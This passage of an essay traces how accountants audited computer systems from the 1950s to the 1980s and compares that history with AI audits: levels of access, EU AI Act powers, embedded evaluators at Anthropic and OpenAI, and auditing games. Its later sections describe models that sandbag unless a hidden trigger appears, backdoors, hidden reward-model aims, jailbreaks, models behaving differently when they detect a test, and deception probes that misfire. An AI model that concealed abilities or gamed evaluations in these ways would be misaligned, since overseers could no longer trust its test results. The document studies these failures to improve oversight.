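Auditing around the computer requires printed records, and in 1956 Blank expected auditors to change their methods once companies stopped producing those records. Davis found in 1968 that this was happening only slowly. The AICPA's *Management, Control and Audit of Advanced EDP Systems* (1977) listed among the aims of new systems that they would stop printing large amounts of detail. Designers also wanted to replace several separate sets of records with one integrated set, and some systems created transactions automatically,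 without a clerk looking at them first.

An auditor can still print a record from such a system, but the printout may not prove much, because someone can alter a record on disk without leaving a trace. The task force warned in its guide that computer records might provide "little evidence" unless the company controlled who could change them. Even an auditor who wanted only to test the records would therefore have to study some of the controls first.

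This is a good reason for the change, but the dates fit it only loosely. The AICPA issued its standard on computer systems in 1974. In 1977 the task force called advanced systems a reality, yet it illustrated them with an imaginary "Ultimate Corporation" that might exist some day. Some large companies already had on-line systems by then. EDP Analyzer described four that the Stanford Research Institute had examined, including a retailer's system that handled more than 65,000 credit approvals a day. If an auditor checked 60 of those approvals at random and found no errors, as many as 5% could still be wrong, or about 3,250 a day.

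Automated decisions gave auditors another reason to examine a program's rules. According to EDP Analyzer, GAO found that federal computers issued more than 1.7 billion checks, bills, requisitions and similar documents a year without anyone reviewing them. One Army program chose which depot would ship goods overseas without first checking whether the nearest depot could supply them. Auditors estimated the unnecessary transport costs at about $900,000 a year. The fault lay in the choice of depot, so every shipment could still have matched its requisition. A Veterans Administration program filled in standard values when information was missing, and overpaid veterans by about $700,000.

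GAO reported in 1976 that in 30 of the 32 cases it studied, the program used incomplete, inappropriate or wrong criteria for its decisions. These findings strengthened the case for examining programs, but they came too late to explain the 1974 standard.

### Auditape

Haskins & Sells introduced Auditape, a package of ready-made audit routines, in 1967. Before that, auditors who wanted to read a client's files by computer usually had to write a program for that client or adapt one written for a particular industry, such as stockbroking. With Auditape, the auditor filled in specification sheets, and cards punched from those sheets controlled the routines. The firm designed it for people with no special knowledge of computers or programming. It could process many kinds of records but ran only on compatible machines.

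Auditape removed one of the main practical objections to using the computer. In one of Davis's examples, programming time made the computer slower than hand work. A ready-made package would presumably have saved much of that time, although the auditors would still have had to learn the layout of the client's files and follow up on the results.

It also let auditors use the computer without examining the client's program. Because it could read every record, it would have answered the complaint that hand methods could not handle large files, but auditors would have known no more about the program than before.

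Audit software could even provide some evidence about controls. The AICPA task force gave the example of an auditor who searches a year's sales for any that broke the company's credit policy. If the search finds an order that exceeded the limit and had no special approval, the control failed at least once. Finding no such order proves little, for the same reason that an empty error listing does.

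By 1977 audit software had become important in large organizations. A survey by the Stanford Research Institute ranked it first among the five most common techniques for auditing computer systems and test data third. The other three were following transactions and their controls through the system, parallel operations, and tagging transactions so auditors could trace them. EDP Analyzer reported the order without percentages, so its account does not show how much more common audit software was than test data.

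Auditape probably did more to make the dispute less urgent than to resolve it. Auditors who had worked around the computer because they could not program now had another option, which also did not require them to test the client's program. But they still had to trust that the file they were reading was the company's real file and that nobody had tampered with it.

### Equity Funding

A common account is that a fraud at the Equity Funding Corporation of America forced auditors to work through the computer. The company sold life insurance together with mutual fund shares, and lent customers the money for their premiums. Its staff recorded fictitious loans and insurance policies, and raised cash by passing the risk on the false policies to other insurers. At the end of 1972, about $2.1 billion of the $3.2 billion of life insurance on the company's books was fictitious. The fraud became public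 in the spring of 1973.

The profession's own inquiry, the AICPA's *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975), concluded instead that "a knowledge of computer audit techniques was not essential" to detecting the fraud. Staff had made the main false entries by hand. They used the computer mostly to produce supporting records that would have taken an enormous amount of clerical work by hand, so the committee preferred to call it a "computer-assisted fraud". It thought that customary procedures, properly applied, would have given reasonable assurance of finding the fraud.

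The false loans are an example of what the committee meant. At the end of 1972, the company's ledger showed about $100 million of loans to customers, but $61 million of those loans did not exist. When the auditors needed a list of the individual loans, staff had the computer print the genuine ones repeatedly until they added up to the ledger total. They hid the repetition by leaving out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number.

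If an auditor picked a line from this list and asked for the documents, the staff could produce a genuine loan file. Tracing more lines would have helped only if the auditor noticed the same loan coming up twice, and the staff had prepared for that by producing papers for a similar loan or forging new ones. But the company had not falsified the borrowers' separate accounts to match the ledger, so an auditor who added up those accounts would have found a total of about $39 million.

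The committee therefore wanted the auditor to control the preparation of the list, include names and full loan numbers, and compare the total with the ledger. The auditor could do this by hand or with audit software. An auditor who used the client's programs would have to review and test them first, which required training in computers. The committee thought such skills were useful, but did not think this fraud had made them necessary.

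It also admitted that ordinary procedures might have missed some of the false assets. These included $21.8 million supposedly owed by two foreign companies that Equity Funding secretly controlled, and a $2 million investment supported by forged papers. Together they made up about 17% of the $143.4 million in fictitious or inflated assets. Testing the company's programs would have done little to expose them, because a program contains no evidence of who owns a company in Panama or Liechtenstein.

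The committee's verdict warrants caution because its members were judging their own profession's standards and did not try to establish which procedures Equity Funding's auditors had followed. The fraud seems to have begun as early as 1964, yet auditors called the company's statements through 1971 fair. Either the auditors had not applied the customary procedures properly, or those procedures were weaker than the committee believed. In May 1975 a federal jury convicted three of the accountants involved, which makes the first explanation more plausible but does not prove that a proper audit would have caught the fraud.

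The Equity Funding fraud could still have added pressure for change, but the dates do not show that it caused the 1974 standard on computer systems. In May 1973 the AICPA's board called for the special committee because the fraud might require changes in auditing standards, and the standard followed the next year. However, auditors had been testing and reading programs for years before the scandal, and the committee recommended no new standards for records kept by computer.

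Its clearest lesson about computers was that people outside the computer department had been able to use the company's machines, programs and files to create false records. A review of who could use the computer might have raised concern, even if every program had worked exactly as documented.

Other cases support the same conclusion. EDP Analyzer reported that users of the system had committed at least 50 of the 69 federal computer crimes GAO examined, and that the most common kind involved entering fictitious transactions. GAO thought better separation of duties might be the greatest single need.

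### What the 1974 standard required

The AICPA's *Effects of EDP on the Auditor's Study and Evaluation of Internal Control* (1974), known as SAS 3, starts from the existing standards' distinction between accounting control, which is "within the scope of the study and evaluation of internal control", and administrative control, which is not. Accounting controls protect a company's assets and keep its financial records reliable. Administrative controls deal with matters such as efficiency and personnel practices, which usually concern an outside auditor only indirectly.

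SAS 3 applied this duty to accounts kept by computer. It covered general controls, including the rules for changing programs, as well as application controls, such as the wholesaler's credit check. An outside auditor could no longer treat the computer department as somebody else's business. The AICPA task force's 1977 guide describes how the study of controls fitted into the rest of the audit:

| Work | Did the auditor have to do it? |
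|---|---|
| Learn how transactions pass through the system and what accounting controls apply | Yes |
| Test whether those controls worked | Yes, before relying on them to justify testing fewer records |
| Run test data or read the client's program | No, if another test gave enough evidence |
| Test some of the records behind material amounts | Yes, however good the controls were |

Suppose two auditors examine the wholesaler in successive years. The first wants to rely on the program's controls, so she runs test orders, checks how the company approves program changes, and then confirms 60 customer balances. The second studies the same controls but decides that testing them would cost too much, so he confirms 200 balances instead of relying on them. If their evidence is sufficient, both have met the standard, although only the first has tested the program.

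The second auditor's method resembles Davis's careful version of auditing around the computer, which already included a review of controls. SAS 3 supported that version but not the careless one, which omitted the review. It also officially recognized one of the main arguments made by people who wanted auditors to test or read programs, that the computer's controls mattered, but it did not require the tests they preferred.

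In 1978 the AICPA's Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities recommended expanding the study of internal control "beyond what is now required". GAO quoted this recommendation in its supplemental standards for government auditors, which took effect on January 1, 1980. The standards explicitly required auditors to review both the general controls over a computer department and the controls in particular applications.

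The AICPA moved toward treating computers as an ordinary part of an audit. Its *Proposed Statement on Auditing Standards* (1983) sought to remove what it called inconsistent language in SAS 3 and clarify that the minimum study of controls was the same for manual and computer systems. The final version, SAS 48, replaced SAS 3 on August 31, 1984, according to a GAO bibliography. Twenty-eight years after Blank defended the old standards, auditors again had one basic rule for both kinds of system, but to follow it they now had to understand the computer's part in the accounts.

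### The specialists

Computer auditors began to organize before Equity Funding collapsed and before the standard was issued. They founded the EDP Auditors Association, which later became ISACA, in 1969, according to ISACA's short history *Computer Technology and Auditing*. This timing suggests that the spread of computers had already created demand for specialists.

The largest study of auditors' work, *Systems Auditability and Control*, appeared in 1977. It began at the Institute of Internal Auditors, where William Perry, who had criticized the phrases "around" and "through" in 1972, became research director in 1974. Members of two Institute committees suspected that internal auditors were not auditing computer systems adequately and asked for an independent study. IBM gave $500,000, and the Institute chose the Stanford Research Institute to do the work.

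The researchers sent their main American questionnaire to 500 organizations that spent at least $22,000 a month renting computer equipment, and 283 replied. They also surveyed government agencies and organizations abroad. They visited 45 of the more than 300 candidates for interviews. The final reports described over 200 controls and 28 audit techniques that organizations were using. IBM asked the researchers to include users of every major brand of computer, which reduced the risk that the study would describe only IBM's customers.

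These were large organizations, and the ones the researchers visited had been selected partly for their audit techniques. The results are therefore better evidence of what leading companies could do than of what a typical company did. According to ISACA, only 15% of corporations in a 1977 poll had a computer audit function.

The study's most useful contribution to the dispute was to separate three jobs: judging whether a system has adequate controls, checking that the controls work, and checking the results of processing. Recomputing a sample of invoices checks the results, but not whether the program stops orders above the credit limit or whether that limit is sensible. People arguing over "around" and "through" had often treated evidence for one job as evidence for another.

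EDP Analyzer reported that the researchers found no organization that had thoroughly compared the costs of computer audits with their savings. People in these organizations believed that better controls would lower total costs, but they could not demonstrate it. That left little basis for a rule requiring test data or program reading in every audit. Participants in the study also thought most available techniques were inadequate even for batch systems, let alone newer ones.

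Specialists could also make it easier for other auditors to avoid the computer. *Computer Auditing is No Longer Optional*, a 1982 article in a Canadian accounting magazine, identified two common problems, according to a summary in a GAO bibliography (1983). General auditors tended to ignore the computerized parts of a system, while specialists failed to assess the computer as part of the whole. At the wholesaler, the specialist might approve the credit check and the general auditor the signed credit forms, without either asking what happened to an order the program rejected.

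Massachusetts Mutual Life Insurance tried to solve this by disbanding its computer audit staff and forming new groups that examined both the manual and the computer work in their assigned areas. To do this, the company had to train its general auditors and rewrite their job descriptions.

### Working around after 1974

The complaints of the late 1970s and early 1980s show that auditors kept auditing around the computer after SAS 3, but they are weaker evidence that anyone disobeyed it. SAS 3 applied to outside auditors in the United States, while EDP Analyzer's 1977 complaint was about internal auditors and the 1982 article addressed Canadian accountants. Lainhart and Snyder wrote about auditors more generally, but said only that auditing around was "probably" the most widely used approach.

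Not every official or professional guide rejected auditing around the computer. The contents page of Touche Ross's 1973 manual listed it among the available techniques. In its 1983 bibliography, GAO wrote that the method was no longer viable "in many cases", so it may still have been viable in others. In another guide, GAO told auditors to evaluate the computer department's controls and the application's controls first. They could then test the system with samples of records, computerized analysis of the files, or test decks.

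Neither side won the dispute over which tests to use, but opinion had moved further since 1956 than that outcome suggests. By the early 1980s, an auditor who wanted to compare documents with printouts had to understand the computer's controls well enough to explain why the comparison was sufficient. Falling use of paper made this harder to explain in some systems, and audit software made it easier in others.

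Later standards were stricter still. The PCAOB's *AU Section 319* states that, for some parts of the financial statements, it may be "not practical or possible" to reduce the risk of missing an error far enough by testing records alone. The auditor then needs evidence that the controls work. One test of an automated control can provide evidence about many transactions, provided the company also controls changes to the program.

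## Which kinds of AI audit correspond to working around and through?

AI audits have no settled rules comparable to the American accounting standards. Much of the argument about these audits is over access, because an AI developer can limit an auditor to typing in questions, which any customer can do.

### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box

The terms used here for kinds of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* by Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), who took the first two from software testing and added the third.

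- **Black-box access** lets an auditor design inputs, send them to the system and study the outputs.
- **White-box access** opens up the system itself. In a neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, the auditor can see the weights, which are the numbers that training sets, and the activations, which are the values the network computes from a particular input. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, and use gradients, which measure how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output.
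- **Outside-the-box access** covers information about how the developer built and deploys the system, such as its training data, source code, documents and internal test results.

Grey-box access also varies in degree. An auditor might see the probability that a model gives to each possible next word, for example, but not the weights behind it. Under what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it. Davis's insurance auditors, by contrast, kept a copy of the program they had tested and used it to calculate the year-end figure. An AI developer has a strong reason to forbid copying, since anyone who copies the weights has the product.

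Not all writers sort these items the same way. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, count source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access. So when an audit report mentions white-box access, the auditor may have studied the weights, the code or both. This is one reason for auditors to disclose exactly what access they had and which methods they used, as Casper and colleagues recommend.

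### The case for black-box access

Cen and Alur consider what an auditor could learn without black-box access and argue that auditors need at least this level of access.

An auditor who sees only the training data cannot tell how the model will behave, because developers can build very different models from the same data. Access to the training procedure has the same drawback, though it can still reveal a questionable decision. Around 2017, Facebook weighted a "reaction" five times as heavily as a "like" when ranking posts in its news feed, which amplified emotional content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the procedure might have made Facebook justify the weighting, but an auditor could not have predicted the feed's exact behavior from that number.

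A third possibility is to show the auditor the model's structure without its weights. When the social media platform X released this information about its recommendation system, readers could see that half of the posts shown to a user came from accounts the user followed, but they could not work out which posts a particular user would see.

People will use only the trained model, and querying is the weakest form of access to it, so Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should always be able to at least query it. They compare querying to crash-testing a car, whereas an auditor with the weights could also inspect every part.

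They also see advantages in stopping there when an audit allows it. The developer reveals fewer trade secrets and less private data. The auditor can test a system before release, in situations that have not yet come up, and can reuse the same test after the developer changes the model's design. Repeating a test also takes few resources. To test a company's human recruiters in the same way, an auditor would have to gather them all and ask them to judge invented applications, and the recruiters could easily hide their real preferences.

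Casper and colleagues reply that there are far too many possible inputs for an auditor to understand a system from its outputs alone. The auditor has to guess which inputs matter, and the results depend on those guesses. Black-box access also prevents the auditor from studying the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer.

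The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice, and that some audits need more access. They disagree with Casper and colleagues mainly about how much more. Cen and Alur think full access to everything that went into a model is often unnecessary, because an audit that has to cover many systems cannot be tailored to each. Casper and colleagues have in mind audits that need closer scrutiny, and want auditors to have more access as the level of scrutiny rises.

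### Four ways to audit a credit model

The pairings below suggest that black-box audits are not the new version of auditing around the computer, even though Davis drew the untested program as a box between an input and an output. These pairings are an interpretation, not an established scheme in either field.

Suppose the wholesaler replaces its fixed credit limit with an AI model. The model reads each order and the customer's history, then accepts the order or holds it for the credit department. An auditor could examine the model in four ways.

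The auditor could review last year's orders and the model's decisions on them. This resembles auditing around the computer, because the auditor works from records of ordinary business and never runs the model. New York City's rules for automated hiring tools favor a similar method. According to Cen and Alur, the required bias audits must use data from the tool's real use unless there is too little of it for a statistically significant result, in which case they may use test data.

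Suppose a hiring tool advanced 90 of 300 male applicants and 42 of 200 female applicants. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so their ratio is 0.70. The auditor knows that the tool advanced men at a higher rate, but not what it would have done if a particular woman had sent in the same résumé under a man's name.

To find that out, the auditor has to query the tool. At the wholesaler, the auditor would invent customers and orders and send them to the model. This is the test data method, which accountants counted as auditing through the computer.

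With white-box access, the auditor could examine the model's weights and activations, which is closest to reading the program. Activations are also somewhat like the records made by "mapping" software, which listed the instructions a program carried out during a test, because they show how the network responded to one particular order.

Finally, the auditor could ask what data the wholesaler trained the model on, who approved the model, what tests it passed and when anyone last changed it. These questions correspond to the controls over the program. As before, they matter because the wholesaler may have changed the model during the year.

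| What the auditor does | Access needed | Counterpart in accounting | Around or through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews logged inputs and outputs | The developer's or user's logs | Comparing documents with printouts | Around |
| Sends chosen prompts to the model | Black-box | Test data | Through |
| Examines weights and activations | White-box | Reading the program | Through |
| Examines training records and change procedures | Outside-the-box | Controls over the program | Careful auditors did this with either method |

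Accountants classified an audit as "through" the computer if the auditor ran or read the program, and as "around" it if the auditor did neither. AI audits are usually classified by whether the auditor can only query the model or can also see inside it. Sending invented orders to a program therefore counts as auditing "through" the computer in accounting but as a "black-box" audit in AI.

This affects which of the old criticisms apply to AI audits. Davis's warning that missing controls do not show up was about auditors who had to wait for a bad transaction to arrive. A black-box tester can send one, but a reviewer of logs has the same problem as those auditors. The reviewer may also need more cooperation, because anyone can query a public chatbot, but only the developer or its customers can provide records of what other people asked it.

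The old arguments for test data do not carry over easily to AI audits, because they depended on features of business programs that AI models may lack.

### When nobody can write down the right answer

An auditor could write "hold" beside the $501 test order before running it, because the company had set a credit limit. If a model makes the decision, the auditor has to ask what it should do with a customer who always pays, but two months late. The wholesaler may have no rule for this, and may have bought the model for that reason.

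Chatbots make the problem worse. If a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, a good answer may prevent an accident but could also help someone make a poisonous gas, so two careful people could grade it differently.

Accountants could judge a set of accounts against an agreed standard, generally accepted accounting principles. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies do not make structured, standardized claims about safety that an outsider could check. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Cotra therefore worries that talk of "auditing" is premature.

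Cen and Alur avoid this difficulty by taking the criteria as given. They then treat an audit as a statistical test of a hypothesis, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption and the other side has the burden of disproving it. The choice of presumption matters a great deal. Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 60 randomly chosen prompts and finds no harmful answers:

- If the presumption is that at least 5% of answers are harmful, the developer has just enough evidence to reject it at the usual 5% level, because 60 clean answers would then turn up less than 5% of the time.
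- If the presumption is that fewer than 5% are harmful, the 60 answers leave it standing. So would five clean answers, or none at all.

The arithmetic is the same as for the accountants' samples, but it works only after someone has decided what counts as harmful, what rate of harmful responses is too high, and which prompts to sample from.

Auditors in the period faced a partly similar problem. The Army program that shipped goods from the wrong depot was following bad rules. GAO's auditors could still find out what the rules were and estimate the cost of a better choice. A model that has learned from examples may have no written rule to criticize.

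### When one case cannot stand for its type

Test data was efficient because one transaction could stand for all the others of its type.

A language model's inputs are harder to sort into types. The model may refuse a dangerous request in one wording and answer it in another. People exploit this with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that black-box tests are unreliable at finding jailbreaks and other failures outside the usual test sets.

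Many models also generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 1% of the time, an auditor who asks once has a 1% chance of seeing it. For a 95% chance, the auditor must ask 299 times, and the result would apply only to that prompt. Testing a single request in 10 languages, with 20 wordings per language and 30 opening conversations per wording, takes 6,000 prompts before any are repeated.

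A computer can send that many prompts, but they no longer stand for the cases the auditor left out. The auditor must again rely on sampling odds, which test data had seemed to make unnecessary. Those odds are valid only if the prompts resemble the ones people will send.

Business programs could also produce unexpected errors of this kind, such as the skipped employee at the plant with 11,600 workers. But once the auditors had found the cause, they could say exactly when the error would recur, and a programmer could remove it. An auditor who finds a successful jailbreak may not know which other wordings would also work.

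Deliberate special cases in a program have a closer parallel in AI models, the "backdoor", which is a hidden response to a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A tester who does not know the trigger is in much the same position as an auditor who does not know that a programmer has exempted his own employee number from a check.

### Weights that nobody wrote

An auditor could read the wholesaler's old credit check in one line of COBOL.

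The credit model has no such line. Its developer chose a structure and a training method, and the training process adjusted the weights until the model's decisions fitted the examples. An auditor can print all the weights, but none is labelled "credit limit", and a single decision may depend on a great many of them. Researchers try to work out what the weights do by using interpretability tools to look for patterns in the weights and activations.

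An auditor can therefore learn much less about an AI system's decisions from its source code than auditors could learn about a payroll program's decisions from its code. An AI system's code specifies how to train and run the network, but most of what the network has learned is in the weights, so Casper and colleagues have good reason to class code as outside the box.

While lobbying over the EU's AI law in 2021, Google argued that there would "always be better methods" than source-code access for verifying an AI system's performance, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point if "source code" means only the code that people wrote. But auditors could also examine the model's weights, and the limits of source code don't establish that input/output tests are sufficient.

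The closest case from the 1960s is the insurance company whose consultant had to recover its commission formulas from the object program. A person had written those formulas, whereas a model may have no compact formula to recover.

### When the test changes the result

Cen and Alur wrote that the results of black-box AI audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to a system's behavior in practice. This assumes that the system treats a test like any other input, and some models do not. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, refers in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) to its earlier work with OpenAI showing that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behavior.

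Touche Ross had a similar worry about programs that could identify the fictitious customer in an integrated test facility. But a programmer had to write the instruction that singled out that customer, and an auditor could look for it in the program listing. A model can detect a test from signs that nobody planted. An invented order for exactly $501 from a customer who owes exactly $500 might be enough to reveal the test.

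Developers can also spoil a test without meaning to. Cotra pointed out that when a model does well on published safety tests, it is hard to know whether training taught it only to do well on those tests. Davis's auditors ran a similar but smaller risk when they borrowed the client's test cases, which the program had already passed.

The accountants' remedy was to make their tests unannounced and realistic. The plant's auditors did not warn the foremen, and they entered their test transactions at the ordinary recorders. AI auditors can likewise try to make their prompts look like real work, though they can't be sure of succeeding.

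Logs of real use are more valuable here because they record answers the model gave when nobody was testing it. An auditor who doubts the test results could compare them with the logs. Auditing around the computer was worse than auditing through it at finding a missing credit check, but its AI counterpart may be better at detecting a model that behaves well only during tests.

### What the EU AI Act allows

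The European Union's AI Act gives regulators, and in some cases private certification firms, a legal right to look inside AI systems. Article 74 covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many hiring tools. National market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products on sale, can have access to a system's documents and to the data sets that its provider used for training and testing. They can obtain the source code only with a reasoned request, and only if two conditions hold:

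1. They need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements.
2. They have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or those checks have proved insufficient.

Many accountants of the 1960s worked in the same order, starting with the documents and turning to the program only if those were not enough. But the term "source code" fits their programs better than it fits a neural network. Unlike Article 74, Annex VII of the Act mentions trained models and their parameters. It gives access to them, where necessary, to notified bodies, the outside organizations, often private firms, that certify some high-risk systems.

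Article 92 covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to judge compliance when the information it has requested from the developer is not enough, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording is broad enough to cover more than querying the model.

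Under the Act's original timetable, both articles apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment the Commission proposed in November 2025 postpones the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices. Regulators can demand source code under Article 74 only to check those requirements, so the amendment also delays any practical use of that power. Article 92 does not depend on the high-risk requirements.

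The Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets, including source code, so a regulator that obtains the code generally cannot publish it. The public may have to accept the regulator's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

### METR inside Anthropic

Other private auditors generally depend on the access developers agree to give. Casper and colleagues reported that, as of early 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading proprietary models had been mainly black-box. By late 2026 two leading developers had begun letting outside evaluators work on their premises.

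Apollo Research had argued for this change in September. Outside evaluators had often tested only the final checkpoint, the version of a model that the developer is about to release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo added that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model. An evaluator might need to know, for instance, whether the company monitors every place where it uses the model. This is a question about controls, which evaluators cannot answer by prompting the model.

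Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026). Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Instead, it would let evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

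The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to the same news article, Anthropic cannot veto a METR report, but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publicly describe these redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the information.

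METR has already used deep access to disagree publicly with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

For this review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the October categories. The review concerned a report from August, so the older terms may still have applied. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed. Readers can therefore tell how much of the argument is missing, but not what was removed.

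A financial auditor's opinion also rests on working papers that investors never see. Investors can interpret the opinion because published standards set out what the auditor must do before signing. Embedded evaluators have no equivalent standards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what they should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

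### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own arrangement on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named four outside organizations, each with a different job:

| Assessor | What it examines | Nearest counterpart in accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Test data, records of real use and controls |
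| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Reading the program |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company's monitoring | Records of processing, test data and controls |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception | Reviewing the client's own test cases |

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. METR's access includes saved versions of the model from the run, records of its actions and OpenAI's monitoring logs.

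The pilots are short. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review on OpenAI's premises.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of the access and the terms that Apollo Research published. Assessors can see model versions, source code, training data, monitoring systems and documents, and talk to researchers, but only "based on what each evaluation needs". Mowshowitz welcomes the program and the choice of assessors, but objects that the program falls short of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

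An employee who notices something odd in one project can ask about another, but an assessor whose access covers one training run may have to negotiate before doing the same. The assessor also cannot ask about a problem that shows up only in records outside the agreed scope. METR can still set its own priorities within that run.

Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

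## Does access to a model's internals improve AI audits?

To test whether access to a model's internals helps, researchers have planted a behavior in a model and asked auditors to find it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can check the auditors' answers. Participants at the 1977 National Bureau of Standards workshop discussed a similar test, in which an auditor would hide a fraud in a program to see whether anyone noticed.

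The evidence for deep access so far is weaker than its advocates might hope. In the one contest that allowed deep access, auditors gained the most from retraining the models. Tools for reading a model's activations helped with some planted behaviors, made no difference with others, and sometimes misled the auditor.

### Contests between people

In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden aim of pleasing its reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three of them found the aim. One of the techniques used was the sparse autoencoder, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026). This tool separates a network's activations into "features", patterns that researchers can often label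 with a concept. An auditor can then see which concepts are active while the model writes an answer.

Marks and colleagues also used methods that need no view of the internals, such as having the model write the user's next message, so the contest does not isolate the contribution of any one technique. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. Training data further complicates the comparison, because a team that can search it may find traces of the aim without examining the weights.

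In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of auditors a harder problem, which was to detect models that were "sandbagging", or concealing an ability during a test. A red team prepared five language models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three were harmless, though two of them had odd habits of style. The auditors had to identify the sandbagging models, and they had a small model that they knew to be harmless for comparison.

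In the first phase, the auditors had 160 hours of work to read transcripts, try different prompts and use "deception probes". A probe is a simple classifier that detects a pattern in a model's activations. These probes used a pattern that distinguishes a model told to act honestly from one told to act dishonestly. In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The percentages below are the auditors' stated confidence that each model was underperforming.

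| Model | What it really did | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking challenges | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The auditors probably exaggerated some of these figures, because the rules rewarded confident answers, but they judged only one of the five models correctly in the first phase. Tossing a coin for each model would give a result this bad or worse about 19% of the time. The auditors even wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They were most suspicious of Yew, which was a padded copy of the small model they already knew to be harmless.

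The probes had been right about Cedar, whose deception scores were high on many tests, both in absolute terms and compared with the harmless model. But the auditors had some reason for not trusting the probes enough to rely on them. Harmless habits of style set off the probes on Baobab and Oak. Maple's scores looked high because the auditors had compared them with too narrow a set of ordinary conversations. Later analysis showed that Oak's scores were no higher when it was underperforming than when the trigger released its full ability.

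The auditors in this phase relied mostly on transcripts and prompts, but they also had white-box evidence, which was arguably their best, so the phase did not test black-box access alone. Transcripts and prompts had worked better in an earlier trial with five simpler models, which the red team had made little effort to disguise. In that trial, the auditors caught one of the two underperforming models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the harmless ones.

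In the second phase, the auditors trained a model on one correct answer from a test and checked whether its score on the test jumped. Cedar's scores rose sharply, so the auditors reversed their verdict on it. They ran out of time before trying this on Yew or on the hacking challenges where Oak underperformed. When Taylor and colleagues later tried it on Oak, the score rose by about 35 percentage points. Harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a science test, and the auditors continued to suspect it.

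Casper and colleagues count such training as white-box access, but it is quite different from reading the weights, because the auditor changes the model and then tests its behavior again. The nearest equivalent in Gopoian's 1966 list of methods is modifying the client's program, which he kept separate from running test data.

### An AI auditor with a choice of tools

Because a human team cannot repeat a contest once it knows the answers, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of people to run the same audit many times with different tools.

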